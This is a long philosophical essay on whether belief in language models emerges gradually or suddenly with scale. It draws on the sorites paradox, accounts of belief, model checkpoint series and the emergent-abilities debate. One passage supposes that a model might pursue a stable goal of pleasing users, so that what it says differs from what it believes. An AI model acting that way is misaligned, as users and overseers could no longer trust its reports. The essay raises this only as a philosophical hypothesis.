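# Model families as a sorites series for belief: do the capacities behind belief grow smoothly or jump with scale?

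## The sorites argument and what it takes to have a belief

A sorites argument moves from a clear case to an absurd conclusion by many steps that each seem too small to matter. The name comes from *soros*, the Greek word for a heap, and historians usually credit the first version to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give the old argument a new subject. Developers build these models in a range of sizes and save copies of them throughout training, so there is a long row of systems between a small network that can do nothing and a large one that converses fluently. Philosophers disagree about whether anything in that row has beliefs. For anyone who thinks that the model at the top does, the argument runs like this:

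1. A large, fully trained language model has beliefs.
2. If a language model has beliefs, so does a model that is very slightly smaller or very slightly less trained.
3. Therefore a tiny network with no training at all has beliefs.

It runs equally well upwards:

1. A tiny network with no training at all has no beliefs.
2. If a network has no beliefs, neither does one that is very slightly larger or very slightly more trained.
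3. Therefore no language model has beliefs, however large it is and however long its training.

The downward conclusion is absurd, because an untrained network starts from random numbers and produces gibberish. The argument also gives no good reason to accept the upward conclusion, though many people do accept it. It would work equally well against any future system that developers reached through small increases in size, whatever that system could do, and parallel reasoning would prove that a million grains of wheat are not a heap.

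The two arguments also share the tolerance premise, that if one member of the series has beliefs, so does its immediate neighbour. This premise is step 2 in both arguments. The two versions are contrapositives of each other, so nobody can consistently accept one and reject the other.

### Heaps and borderline cases

Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, presents the heap as three judgments that each seem true but contradict one another. Ten thousand grains make a heap, one grain does not, and adding or removing one grain never changes whether a collection is a heap. The case of belief has the same form. The networks run from a₁, the tiny untrained one, to a_N, the largest and most trained. If B(aₙ) means "aₙ has beliefs", the three judgments are B(a_N), not-B(a₁) and, for every n, if B(aₙ₊₁) then B(aₙ). Applying the conditional N − 1 times, starting from B(a_N), gives B(a₁).

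The obvious response is to reject the tolerance premise, and the logician George Boolos found a reason to do so that does not depend on the paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* illustrates his point with the word "child". The premise that one more day never ends a childhood implies that if a one-day-old is a child, so is a person 36,500 days old. No one believes that conditional, so the premise must be false. But in ordinary logic, rejecting the premise has the unwelcome consequence that childhood has a last day. For models, the matching consequence is that some aₙ has no beliefs while aₙ₊₁ has some, so a single tiny change turned a non-believer into a believer. Theories of vagueness are largely rival ways of avoiding or accepting this consequence.

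A word is vague if it has, or could have, borderline cases and seems to have no sharp cut-off. In a borderline case, the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows the relevant facts. Égré's example is a man 180 cm tall. There is no absolute answer to whether he counts as tall, and measuring him more precisely would not provide one. "Prime number" is general, since it covers infinitely many numbers, but it is not vague.

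Much of the present uncertainty about whether language models have beliefs may come from missing facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes relative borderline cases, which are unsettled only under one way of finding out, from absolute ones, which no possible inquiry could settle. A boy who looks like a borderline case of "obese" until his mother works out his body mass index is a relative case. Similarly, a researcher who has not yet asked a mid-sized model the same question in forty wordings does not know whether its answers hold steady, but more experiments will settle that. Only the doubt that remains after all the experiments comes from the vagueness of "belief".

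"Belief" is probably vague in more than one respect. "Tall" leaves open how much height is enough, but Égré points out that a word like "intelligent" also leaves open which qualities matter and how to combine them. Two people could agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether it has beliefs, because one gives most weight to steady answers and the other to what happens inside the model.

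### How a network becomes a series

A language model is a neural network (a web of simple calculating units) that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its parameters, or weights, are the adjustable numbers that determine the probabilities it gives for any text. A training step is one small adjustment of the parameters, meant to make the model better at predicting real text. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that developers save at a given step. The random seed is a number that fixes the starting parameters and the order of the training data. A model family, such as the Pythia models, is a set of models that developers train with the same recipe and that differ mainly in their number of parameters. "Scale" can mean either that number or the amount of data and computation used in training.

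Each small adjustment to a model during training is a close counterpart to the grain of wheat. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in". A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. It learns to do this through slight adjustments, each of which makes the correct next token a little more probable. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) puts the number of training examples behind the final state in the millions or billions. Nothing in the procedure marks any one adjustment as the moment when the model came to believe that New Orleans is in Louisiana.

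Small steps alone do not make a sorites series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions:

- There is a finite ordering of values on a dimension that decides whether the word applies, as height does for "tall".
- Neighbours in the ordering are indistinguishable or differ only slightly.
- The word is true of the value at one end and false of the value at the other.

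Slight differences between neighbours are easy to get in principle, since one training step or one extra parameter will do. (The models that developers actually release stand much further apart.)

The clear cases at the two ends are more contentious. Some philosophers and computer scientists deny that any language model belongs at the believing end, because they think such a system only predicts sequences of text. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with the way it reaches the goal. Evolution shaped humans for reproductive success, but humans track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Millière and Buckner call the same mistake the "redescription fallacy". The reply removes an objection but leaves open whether models have beliefs. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that they do, starting from the everyday observation that chatbots answer questions.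 On their view, answering makes no sense without beliefs and intentions. This argument will not persuade a sceptic who doubts that chatbots really answer questions.

A reader persuaded by neither side can treat step 1 of the downward argument as a supposition. Someone who doubts that models have beliefs still faces the sorites problem, because it also arises for human belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes a child who learns to say "Daddy is a doctor" with no real understanding and years later fully grasps what it means. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested that at some point in between, the child is best described as "half" believing it.

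The remaining condition, a dimension that determines whether the word applies, is the hardest to meet. Parameter count does not determine who has beliefs, because a network with a hundred billion parameters has that many even before training, when it cannot finish a sentence. Nor does the amount of training, because a network with a few hundred parameters would stay useless however long it trained. Size and training matter because they tend to produce other things, such as consistent answers or internal states that track what is true. If there is a decisive dimension, it is one of these other things, and which one depends on what belief is.

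### Three accounts of belief

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Philosophers agree on roughly this much but disagree about what having the attitude consists in.

On representational accounts, to believe that garden snails are hermaphrodites is to have an internal representation with that content that plays the right part in reasoning and action. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* reviews the conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. Two of these are that internal states carry information about the world and that they help cause what the system does. Some theorists also require reasoning with these states to follow familiar patterns, or their structure to mirror that of the things they represent. Others require that a selection process, such as evolution or training,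 produced them. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all these conditions.

They stop short of attributing beliefs to models, however. A belief has to guide behaviour with some stability, and a slight change in the wording of a question can change what a model does. They regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, and they sketch two possible replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent whose beliefs last as long as the conversation. Or a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the shifting answers, in which case what the model says differs from what it believes. But if a model's words are a poor guide to its beliefs, then steady answers are weaker evidence of belief too, and the evidence has to come almost entirely from what researchers can find inside the model.

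Fred Dretske, one of the best-known defenders of a representational account of belief, did not conclude that belief has a sharp cut-off, though the account might seem to imply one because a system either stores a given representation or does not. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them away from oxygen-rich water. Dretske allowed that the magnets represent something but denied that bacteria have full-fledged beliefs. He thought the dispute over how rich a system's representations must be before it has beliefs was about where to put the boundary of a word.

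Dispositional accounts of belief set aside what is inside the believer's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on belief imagines an alien, Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and follows football. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, almost regardless of what is in his head. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel defends a view of this kind, on which whether someone believes something depends entirely on facts near the surface. He compares belief to a personality trait. To be an extravert just is to be prone to act, think and feel as extraverts do, whatever one's brain is like.

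The feelings in that pattern make it hard to apply to language models, because nobody knows how to test whether a model has any. Schwitzgebel therefore defines a substitute, "belief*", that leaves consciousness out. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently gives that answer when asked, often uses the fact when it is relevant, rarely outputs the opposite or a claim not to know, and commonly draws the obvious consequences. This behavior must also be fairly stable unless new evidence turns up.

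Schwitzgebel found that models did well by this standard on common knowledge, such as the capital of France. In March 2025 he also asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and ended on cobalt, which is correct. He concluded that the models of that time probably had no belief* on the matter. Those models are out of date, but they illustrate how one system can be a clear case of believing one proposition and a doubtful case for another. "Believes that Paris is the capital of France" and "has beliefs" may therefore start to apply at different places in the series. If a single steady belief were enough, "has beliefs" would start to apply early, with the first familiar fact. Herrmann and Levinstein note that Donald Davidson thought a lone belief was impossible, because he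 held that a state that does not cohere with a larger system of beliefs is not a belief at all.

Schwitzgebel expects no sharp line between a model's beliefs* and its "wobbly responding", and he counts the imprecision of his conditions as an advantage. He has also claimed that dispositionalism, unlike representationalism, can handle in-between beliefs, such as those of the half-believing child. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that his revisions to the dispositional account do not succeed. Stalnaker's treatment of the child suggests that other accounts can handle such cases too. He describes the half-belief by its content, saying that the child can rule out some possibilities in which Daddy is not a doctor, and more as understanding grows.

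Interpretationists also start from behaviour, but they take the position of an observer trying to predict it. Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways to do this. We can predict a diver's arc through the air from physics, and we can predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill from knowing what hearts are for. The efficient way to predict that a woman will board up her windows, make certain phone calls and stock up on provisions is to suppose that she believes a hurricane may be coming and will act sensibly. On Dennett's account, having beliefs is just behaving in patterns that this last method captures. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs.

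In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) discuss a compact version of interpretationism from Goldstein and Lederman, on which a system has a given set of beliefs and desires just when someone who assumes that it is rational and has that set can predict what it does "sufficiently well". This criterion depends on the word "sufficiently", which is vague, and it gives no number. An interpretationist who finds that prediction improves steadily along a model family therefore has no obvious point at which to say that belief begins.

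Some philosophers add a requirement that is compatible with any of these accounts. Grace Helton argues that nobody believes something unless they can change their mind about it, because believers are obliged to revise a belief in the face of strong counter-evidence, and no one is obliged to do what they cannot do. This seems to be a problem for language models, whose parameters ordinarily stay fixed after training. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models do learn within a conversation. For example, a model that sees the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi in a prompt will often do better when asked for Marie Curie's. If they are right, revision within a conversation is one of the things to measure.

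### Four standards for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein make the representational idea testable. They think that behaviour is weak evidence of belief in language models, but that researchers have complete access to the models' internals. As a model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to read a piece of information from them. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a representation found this way counts as a belief.

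*Accuracy* means that the representation is mostly correct where the model ought to know the answer. A probe that reads it should find "true" for "Paris is the capital of France" and "false" for "Penguins can fly". The test works only with settled facts, so it can't use claims about string theory. Accuracy is also too weak by itself, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth across a list of settled facts, and a probe might have picked up one of those instead.

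*Coherence* means that the representation respects logic and meaning. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same situation, so a model should judge them the same way. A model that strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. Researchers can check coherence without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should still be certain that it is either even or odd.

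*Uniformity* means that one method of reading the representation works across subjects, so that a probe for beliefs about where cities are also works for beliefs about which numbers are larger. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this standard is partly for researchers' convenience. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single representation of truth.

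*Use* means that the model relies on the representation when it produces text. In their imagined example, someone is leaving the house in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" reads as false, and the model recommends the newspaper. That would be evidence that the probe had found a representation the model uses, not just a pattern that has no effect on its output.

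A representation can meet each of the four standards to a greater or lesser degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold for passing. They say that the more fully it meets them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like, so we should expect borderline cases. They also give no rule for weighing one standard against another, which leaves the kind of vagueness that Égré finds in "intelligent". Herrmann and Levinstein are reluctant to require that a model's beliefs stay stable while training is still changing its parameters. On that approach, each checkpoint is judged on its own state, as each member of a sorites series should be.

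The degree to which a system is a believer is easily confused with credence, which is a degree of confidence in a proposition. A full-fledged believer can have a credence of 0.6 in rain. A borderline believer is a system to which the word "believer" only doubtfully applies, however confident its answers.

A belief-relevant capacity is a measurable ability that some account treats as necessary for having beliefs or as evidence of having them. The accounts pick out different ones:

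- **Representational accounts:** internal states that track truth or the state of the world and that shape the model's output.
- **Dispositional accounts:** the same answer to a question in different wordings, along with the inferences that go with it.
- **Interpretationism:** behaviour that an observer can predict by attributing a single belief.
- **Helton's requirement:** a change of answer when the evidence changes.

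## Arranging models by size and training time into a series

Researchers who study how language models change with size and training often use Pythia, a suite that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023 (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023). It has eight sizes, from 70 million parameters (70M) to 12 billion (12B). Biderman and colleagues trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a large public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without its near-duplicates. Each model trained for 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens, or about 300 billion tokens. They saved a copy of each model before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. This gives 154 checkpoints per model, or 1,232 for the eight models trained on the ordinary Pile.

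All eight models were trained on the same text in the same order, and in batches of the same size, although developers usually give small models smaller batches. The larger models have wider layers (the stages through which a network processes text) and usually more of them, but the number of layers doesn't rise steadily with size, since the 1B model has 16 and the smaller 410M model has 24. The larger models were also trained with a lower learning rate, which controls how big each adjustment is.

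Pythia only partly meets the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's three conditions for a sorites series, which concern the dimension that orders the series, its neighbouring members and its two ends.

### How far apart the neighbours are

The sizes are too far apart. Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring size without the embedding parameters, which only convert tokens into numbers and back, and which make up nearly three-quarters of the smallest model. On that measure the row looks like this:

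| Model | Parameters without embeddings | Ratio to the next smaller model | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19 million | – | 6 |
| 160M | 85 million | 4.5 | 12 |
| 410M | 302 million | 3.6 | 24 |
| 1B | 806 million | 2.7 | 16 |
| 1.4B | 1.2 billion | 1.5 | 24 |
| 2.8B | 2.5 billion | 2.1 | 32 |
| 6.9B | 6.4 billion | 2.6 | 32 |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 1.8 | 36 |

Each Pythia model is, on average, about 2.5 times the size of the one before it. A series for "tall" with that spacing would put a toddler of 70 cm next to an adult of 175 cm, and nobody would feel pressure to call the toddler tall because the adult is. Similarly, someone who thinks that the 6.9B model has beliefs can deny that the 2.8B model has any without defending an implausibly sharp cut-off. Pythia gets from its smallest model to its largest in seven steps, whereas increases of 1% at a time would take about 640.

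Training time gives a much finer series than size does. For most of training, neighbouring checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is 0.7% of the whole run. The relative gaps are large at first, since the checkpoint at step 2,000 has had twice as much training as the one at step 1,000. By the end, each checkpoint has had only 0.7% more training than the one before.

*Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that even a gap of 1,000 steps between checkpoints is the sum of many separate updates. Biderman and colleagues published their training code and a tool for reconstructing the exact order of the data, so anyone with enough computing power could in principle retrain a model and save a copy after every update from one checkpoint to the next.

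Those missing checkpoints would be most useful early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracks the readout, the last set of parameters in the network, which turns its internal activations into a score for each token. In three Pythia models, the readout reorganised most between step 512 and about step 1,600, and the only released checkpoints in that period are at steps 512 and 1,000. At step 1,000, Pythia 1B scores "is" higher than "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". But when the readout from the end of training is applied to the same internal state, the correct "are" scores higher. A representational account of belief and a dispositional one might therefore place the same capacity at different points in the series.

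The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, have far longer training runs than the Pythia models, but their sizes are no more closely spaced. OLMo 2 comes in 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B, and OLMo 3 in 7B and 32B. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists checkpoints for OLMo 3 7B up to step 1,413,814 in the first of three training stages.

OLMo 2 1B also has closely spaced early checkpoints. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, used 37 of them, one every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. By step 1,000, a probe could separate sentences with morally loaded words from neutral ones. Until about step 5,000, it could not separate sentences whose moral character depends on how milder words combine, such as lying to protect a brother and lying to humiliate him. A study with checkpoints only at steps 0 and 8,000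 would have made the two abilities seem to appear together.

Researchers seldom use all the available checkpoints. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses about 20 per model. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses all 154 for a 14M version of Pythia but only 20 for the larger sizes. Some released checkpoints are also faulty. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) left out Pythia 2.8B because some of its checkpoints had duplicate weights. Among the sizes they kept, probe accuracy clearly rose with training only from 1B upwards.

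Models finely spaced in size are harder to find. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes later additions to Pythia, which include models of 14M and 31M parameters and nine further random seeds for each size up to 410M. The new sizes extend the range downwards but don't fill its gaps. *DataDecide* (2025) offers models trained on 25 collections of text, but none above 1B parameters. A nested network, in which parts of a large model also work as complete smaller models, could supply many sizes from a single training run.

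An even simpler way to take tiny steps in size, in principle, is to set the parameters of a trained 12B model to zero, one at a time, until none is left. Each model in this series differs from its neighbour by one parameter in twelve billion, and the last can do nothing. But these are damaged copies of one large model, so we could not learn from them what happens when developers train a slightly smaller one.

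### What two sizes can hide

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, July 2026) shows why the gaps in size are a problem. The study tested whether models can work out what a character believes from what that character could see. In a typical item, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model must complete "Carol thinks the cup is", and the right answer is "blue". Both colours appear in the text and the order of the painters varies at random, so a model cannot pass by repeating the last colour mentioned.

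Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed the task. Pythia 2.8B tended to name the most recent colour, and Falcon3 3B was unreliable. Qwen2.5 3B got 87% right, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on which painter came last. Three 7B models solved the task whatever the order. Steele and colleagues describe the ability as emerging sharply between 3B and 7B.

But measuring only two sizes doesn't show whether accuracy jumps or rises gradually. If accuracy were 55% at 3B and 95% at 7B, it might jump at 5.2B or climb evenly between the two sizes. If it climbed evenly, a series of models that each had 1% more parameters than the last would take about 85 steps to get from 3B to 7B, and each step would add less than half a percentage point. Steele and colleagues gave each model they tested 200 items, few enough that chance alone typically moves a score by about three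 points. Their test therefore couldn't distinguish neighbouring models in the series, so the series would meet the sorites requirement that neighbours be indistinguishable.

There are other reasons to be careful with the boundary. Only Qwen models were tested at both sizes, so something besides size may explain the difference in the other families. The result also depended on the prompt. When Steele and colleagues included four worked examples, a 3B model reached 87% regardless of order. The boundary held up better on a harder task, where the text states both the cup's real colour and the colour Anna believes it to be, and the model must give whichever one the question asks for. Worked examples raised a 7B model to 95% on this task, but led the 3B model to use a strategy that depended on clause order.

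In a related test of many more models, accuracy rose gradually with size on average. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 models from five families short stories in which one character moves an object while another is either present or away. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the two places where the second character might look. Each tenfold increase in parameters went with about 8 percentage points more accuracy. At that rate, going from 3B to 7B would add only three points. Individual models varied a lot around this trend, and the best performer, OLMo 2 13B, beat the 32B version. An average over five families could also hide a jump within one of them. The tasks and scoring differ too, so the two studies do not strictly contradict each other, but someone who read only the July study would probably be too confident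 that there is a jump.

Both tests measure whether a model can attribute beliefs to someone else, not whether it has beliefs itself. Three-year-olds usually fail tests of this kind, though they obviously have beliefs. A program might also pass by picking up on a few patterns in the text. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the internal states they found count as beliefs.

### Two dimensions and one order

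Even if its models were perfectly spaced, Pythia would form a grid rather than a single row, with size along one side and training time along the other. A model that is both larger and trained for longer than another clearly comes later in the series, but there is no obvious way to order a 12B model at step 1,000 and a 160M model at step 143,000.

Parameter count alone gives the wrong order in at least one case. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) ran the stories about moved objects on checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 2 in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*. Pythia stayed at chance at every size tested, up to 12B. So did OLMo 2 1B, although it trained on 4 trillion tokens, about 13 times as many as Pythia. Only OLMo 2 7B and 13B improved, and only late in the first stage of training, so a 7B model with long training beat a 12B model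 with short training. The two families also differ in training recipe, but size and training time interact within Pythia too. Biderman and colleagues found that after step 65,000, Pythia models of 2.8B and above began to do better on tasks whose key terms were common in the training data. Smaller models mostly did not show this pattern, however long they trained.

One remedy is to multiply parameters by training tokens, which gives a figure roughly proportional to the computation that training used. This puts every model on a single line, but models that share a place on the line can behave quite differently. Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 1B come out almost level, at 3.6 × 10²¹ and 4 × 10²¹. Rivière and colleagues report the following accuracies, averaged over the course of training:

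| Model | Stories where the character has a false belief | Stories where the character has a true belief |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 47% | 53% |
| Pythia 1B | 49% | 53% |
| Pythia 12B | 34% | 64% |

OLMo 2 1B performed close to chance, while Pythia 12B tended to favor the object's actual location. Within Pythia, the larger model did better on one kind of story and worse on the other, so we can't say which model is further along without first deciding how much each kind of story counts.

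Longer training can also make a model worse at some tasks. Late in the first stage of training, OLMo 2 13B suddenly got worse at stories where the character knows about the move and the last sentence contains a word like "thinks". At the same time, it got better at stories where the character does not know about the move and the text only describes her going to look.

The simplest way to avoid the ordering problem is to fix the size and follow one model through its training. A single training run has a definite order, and its neighbours can be as close as anyone likes. This series still does not meet the encyclopedia's first condition, because the number of steps does not determine which models have beliefs. But the paradox seems to require less than that. The tolerance premise is tempting whenever two neighbours differ only slightly in everything that could matter to belief, and one training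 step usually changes a network only slightly. The model may gain in one respect and lose in another along the way, but the argument still works as long as every step is small and the two ends are clear cases.

### Whether the top end is a clear case

The series starts with an untrained network, which clearly has no beliefs. It ends with a fully trained 12B model that only continues text, and many people would hesitate to call that model a believer.

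Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that no model of this kind has beliefs. He distinguishes the bare model, meaning the architecture and its trained parameters, from the larger system that developers build around it. He says that someone who gives a bare model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next in human text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question. So is "the Shire" when the text is about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring, and "little star" after "Twinkle twinkle". The bare model does the same thing in all three cases, though the first answer concerns the real world, the second a fictional one, and the third is hardly about facts. In Shanahan's view, knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing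 that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and confusing the two is a category mistake.

Shanahan adds that to have any beliefs at all, a believer must be able to tell truth from falsehood, and part of that is updating on evidence from the world. A bare model has no access to an external reality it could check its words against. He rejects the idea that large models have developed internal mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief, arguing that such mechanisms cannot in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true.

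If Shanahan is right, Pythia contains no sorites series for belief. More parameters and more training would only make the models better at prediction, and all 1,232 would clearly lack beliefs. The tolerance premise would be true of every pair without leading to a paradox.

The claim about internal mechanisms is the weakest part of his case. What people write about Rwanda depends partly on where Rwanda is, so a network that predicts such text well might develop internal states that track the facts. Finding out whether it does takes experiments, not just a description of its task. Herrmann and Levinstein make much the same point in their reply to sceptics. The demand for contact with evidence is harder to answer. Most people who believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda have only read it somewhere, but they could look at a map or ask someone who has been there, and a bare model cannot.

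Belief at the top end of the series may be only a supposition, but people who accept that Pythia 12B has beliefs still have to say where in the training run belief begins, or explain why there is no such place. The series is also useful without any assumption about belief, because a belief-relevant capacity, such as giving steady answers, may be clearly present at the top and is clearly absent at step 0.

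The series can also extend to more capable systems. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists versions of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 from successive stages of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Developers train these models first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* reports that checkpoints of the Instruct version of OLMo 2 7B are available for every 60 steps. One model's checkpoints can therefore run from random numbers to a working assistant, mostly in small steps.

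Shanahan would not accept the assistant as a clear case either. He thinks this further training only skews the model's distribution of text, and that a simple chatbot still lacks the necessary contact with the world. But he does not claim that a system based on a language model could never have beliefs. He imagines one that forms hypotheses about an image, checks them, perhaps by asking a person, and then retrains to stop making the false statements. He writes that talk of belief in that case "would perhaps be less problematic".

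Contact with evidence also comes in degrees. A system might check one answer in a thousand against the world, or two in a thousand, or all of them. Anyone who accepts Shanahan's condition, and thinks that some possible machine would meet it, faces a new sorites series based on how often a system checks its answers instead of on its parameters and training steps. Adding a search tool to a bare model does not seem to create a sharp boundary, because a system would hardly become a believer by using the tool once.

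## Whether abilities appear suddenly or the test makes them seem to

The claim that language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow comes mainly from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a survey of earlier results. Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". This definition doesn't require a sudden rise, so an ability that grew evenly across a hundred model sizes could meet it. But in the results they collected, scores stayed near the level of random guessing over a wide range of sizes, then rose well above it. They concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

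Some of their examples, with sizes in billions of parameters:

| What the model had to do | Model | Size at which the score rose |
|---|---|---|
| Add and subtract three-digit numbers | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 13B |
| Add and subtract four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175B |
| Answer exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3 | 175B |
| Answer questions truthfully (the TruthfulQA test) | Gopher (DeepMind) | 280B |
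| Recognise the sense of a word in context | PaLM (Google) | 540B |

Other examples concern ways of using a model. Prompting a model to write out intermediate steps helped with maths problems only at around 100 billion parameters. In a family of Anthropic models, asking a model whether its own proposed answer was true predicted its accuracy better than standard methods did only at 52 billion parameters.

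The size at which an ability appears can differ between models. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62B version of PaLM beat chance but the larger GPT-3 (175B) and Google's LaMDA (137B) did not. They suggest that better training data or a different architecture may explain the difference.

The gaps in size between models are also large. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports three-digit addition scores of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The apparent leap from 8% to 80% spans a more than 13-fold increase in size, so these scores can't show whether the ability jumped or grew evenly. The same is true of the 3B and 7B models that Steele and colleagues compared.

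### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

Wei and colleagues recognized that their scoring might partly explain the sudden jumps. If a test gives no credit for a partly correct answer, a model can improve for a long time before its score rises. They doubted that this fully explained the jumps, because scores also rose sharply on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer that could be partly correct.

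Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that scoring could explain both kinds of case. Their argument starts from a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss on a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. Within a model family, average loss tends to fall smoothly as the number of parameters, *N*, increases. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate this with a power law:

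loss(*N*) = (*N*/*c*)^α, where *c* is a positive constant and α is negative.

The probability of getting a single token right is then

*p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α),

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that a correct answer has *L* tokens and that the test gives credit only if all of them are right. If the model's errors are independent of one another, it passes with a probability of about *p* to the power *L*. For an answer of five tokens, the figures are:

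| Probability that each token is right | Probability that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 percentage points to the all-or-nothing score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42, even though both steps reduce the average number of wrong tokens by exactly one. Longer answers exaggerate the effect. With 20 tokens, the same four models would score about 0, 0, 0.12 and 0.36.

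A small test makes the early part of the curve look even flatter. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.3 will get a five-token answer right about once in 400 attempts. On a 100-question test, it will usually score zero, as will a model with half its per-token accuracy.

Multiple-choice tests distort results in another way. The usual scoring rule gives 1 if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. When there are two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from 0 to 1. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, so lower is better. The same change would improve it only from 0.26 to 0.24.

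A metric artefact is an apparent jump that comes from the scoring and not from the model. The usual check is to rescore the same answers with a continuous metric, on which a small change in the model's probabilities always makes a small change in the score. Even all-or-nothing scoring of long answers is continuous in this sense if we measure the probability of a fully correct answer. That probability, *p* to the power 5, rises steeply in places, but raising *p* by 0.001 never raises it by more than half a percentage point. The multiple-choice metric is discontinuous on each question, but the average over a long test jumps only if many questions flip together.

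### Tests of the mirage explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted only fully correct answers, accuracy on longer answers stayed flat as the models grew, then rose suddenly. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this metric the models improved smoothly with size. When they used more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on the original metric, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as *p* to the power *L* predicts.

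However, only four sizes of GPT-3 were available, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Four points are too few to establish whether the curve is smooth or jumps.

The second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if emergent abilities are real, they should show up under any reasonable metric. But they found signs of them under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list Wei had compiled by hand appeared under two metrics, the multiple-choice one and exact match (credit only for a fully correct answer). When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. They also warned that BIG-Bench has so many combinations of task, metric and model family that some are likely to show apparent jumps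 by chance.

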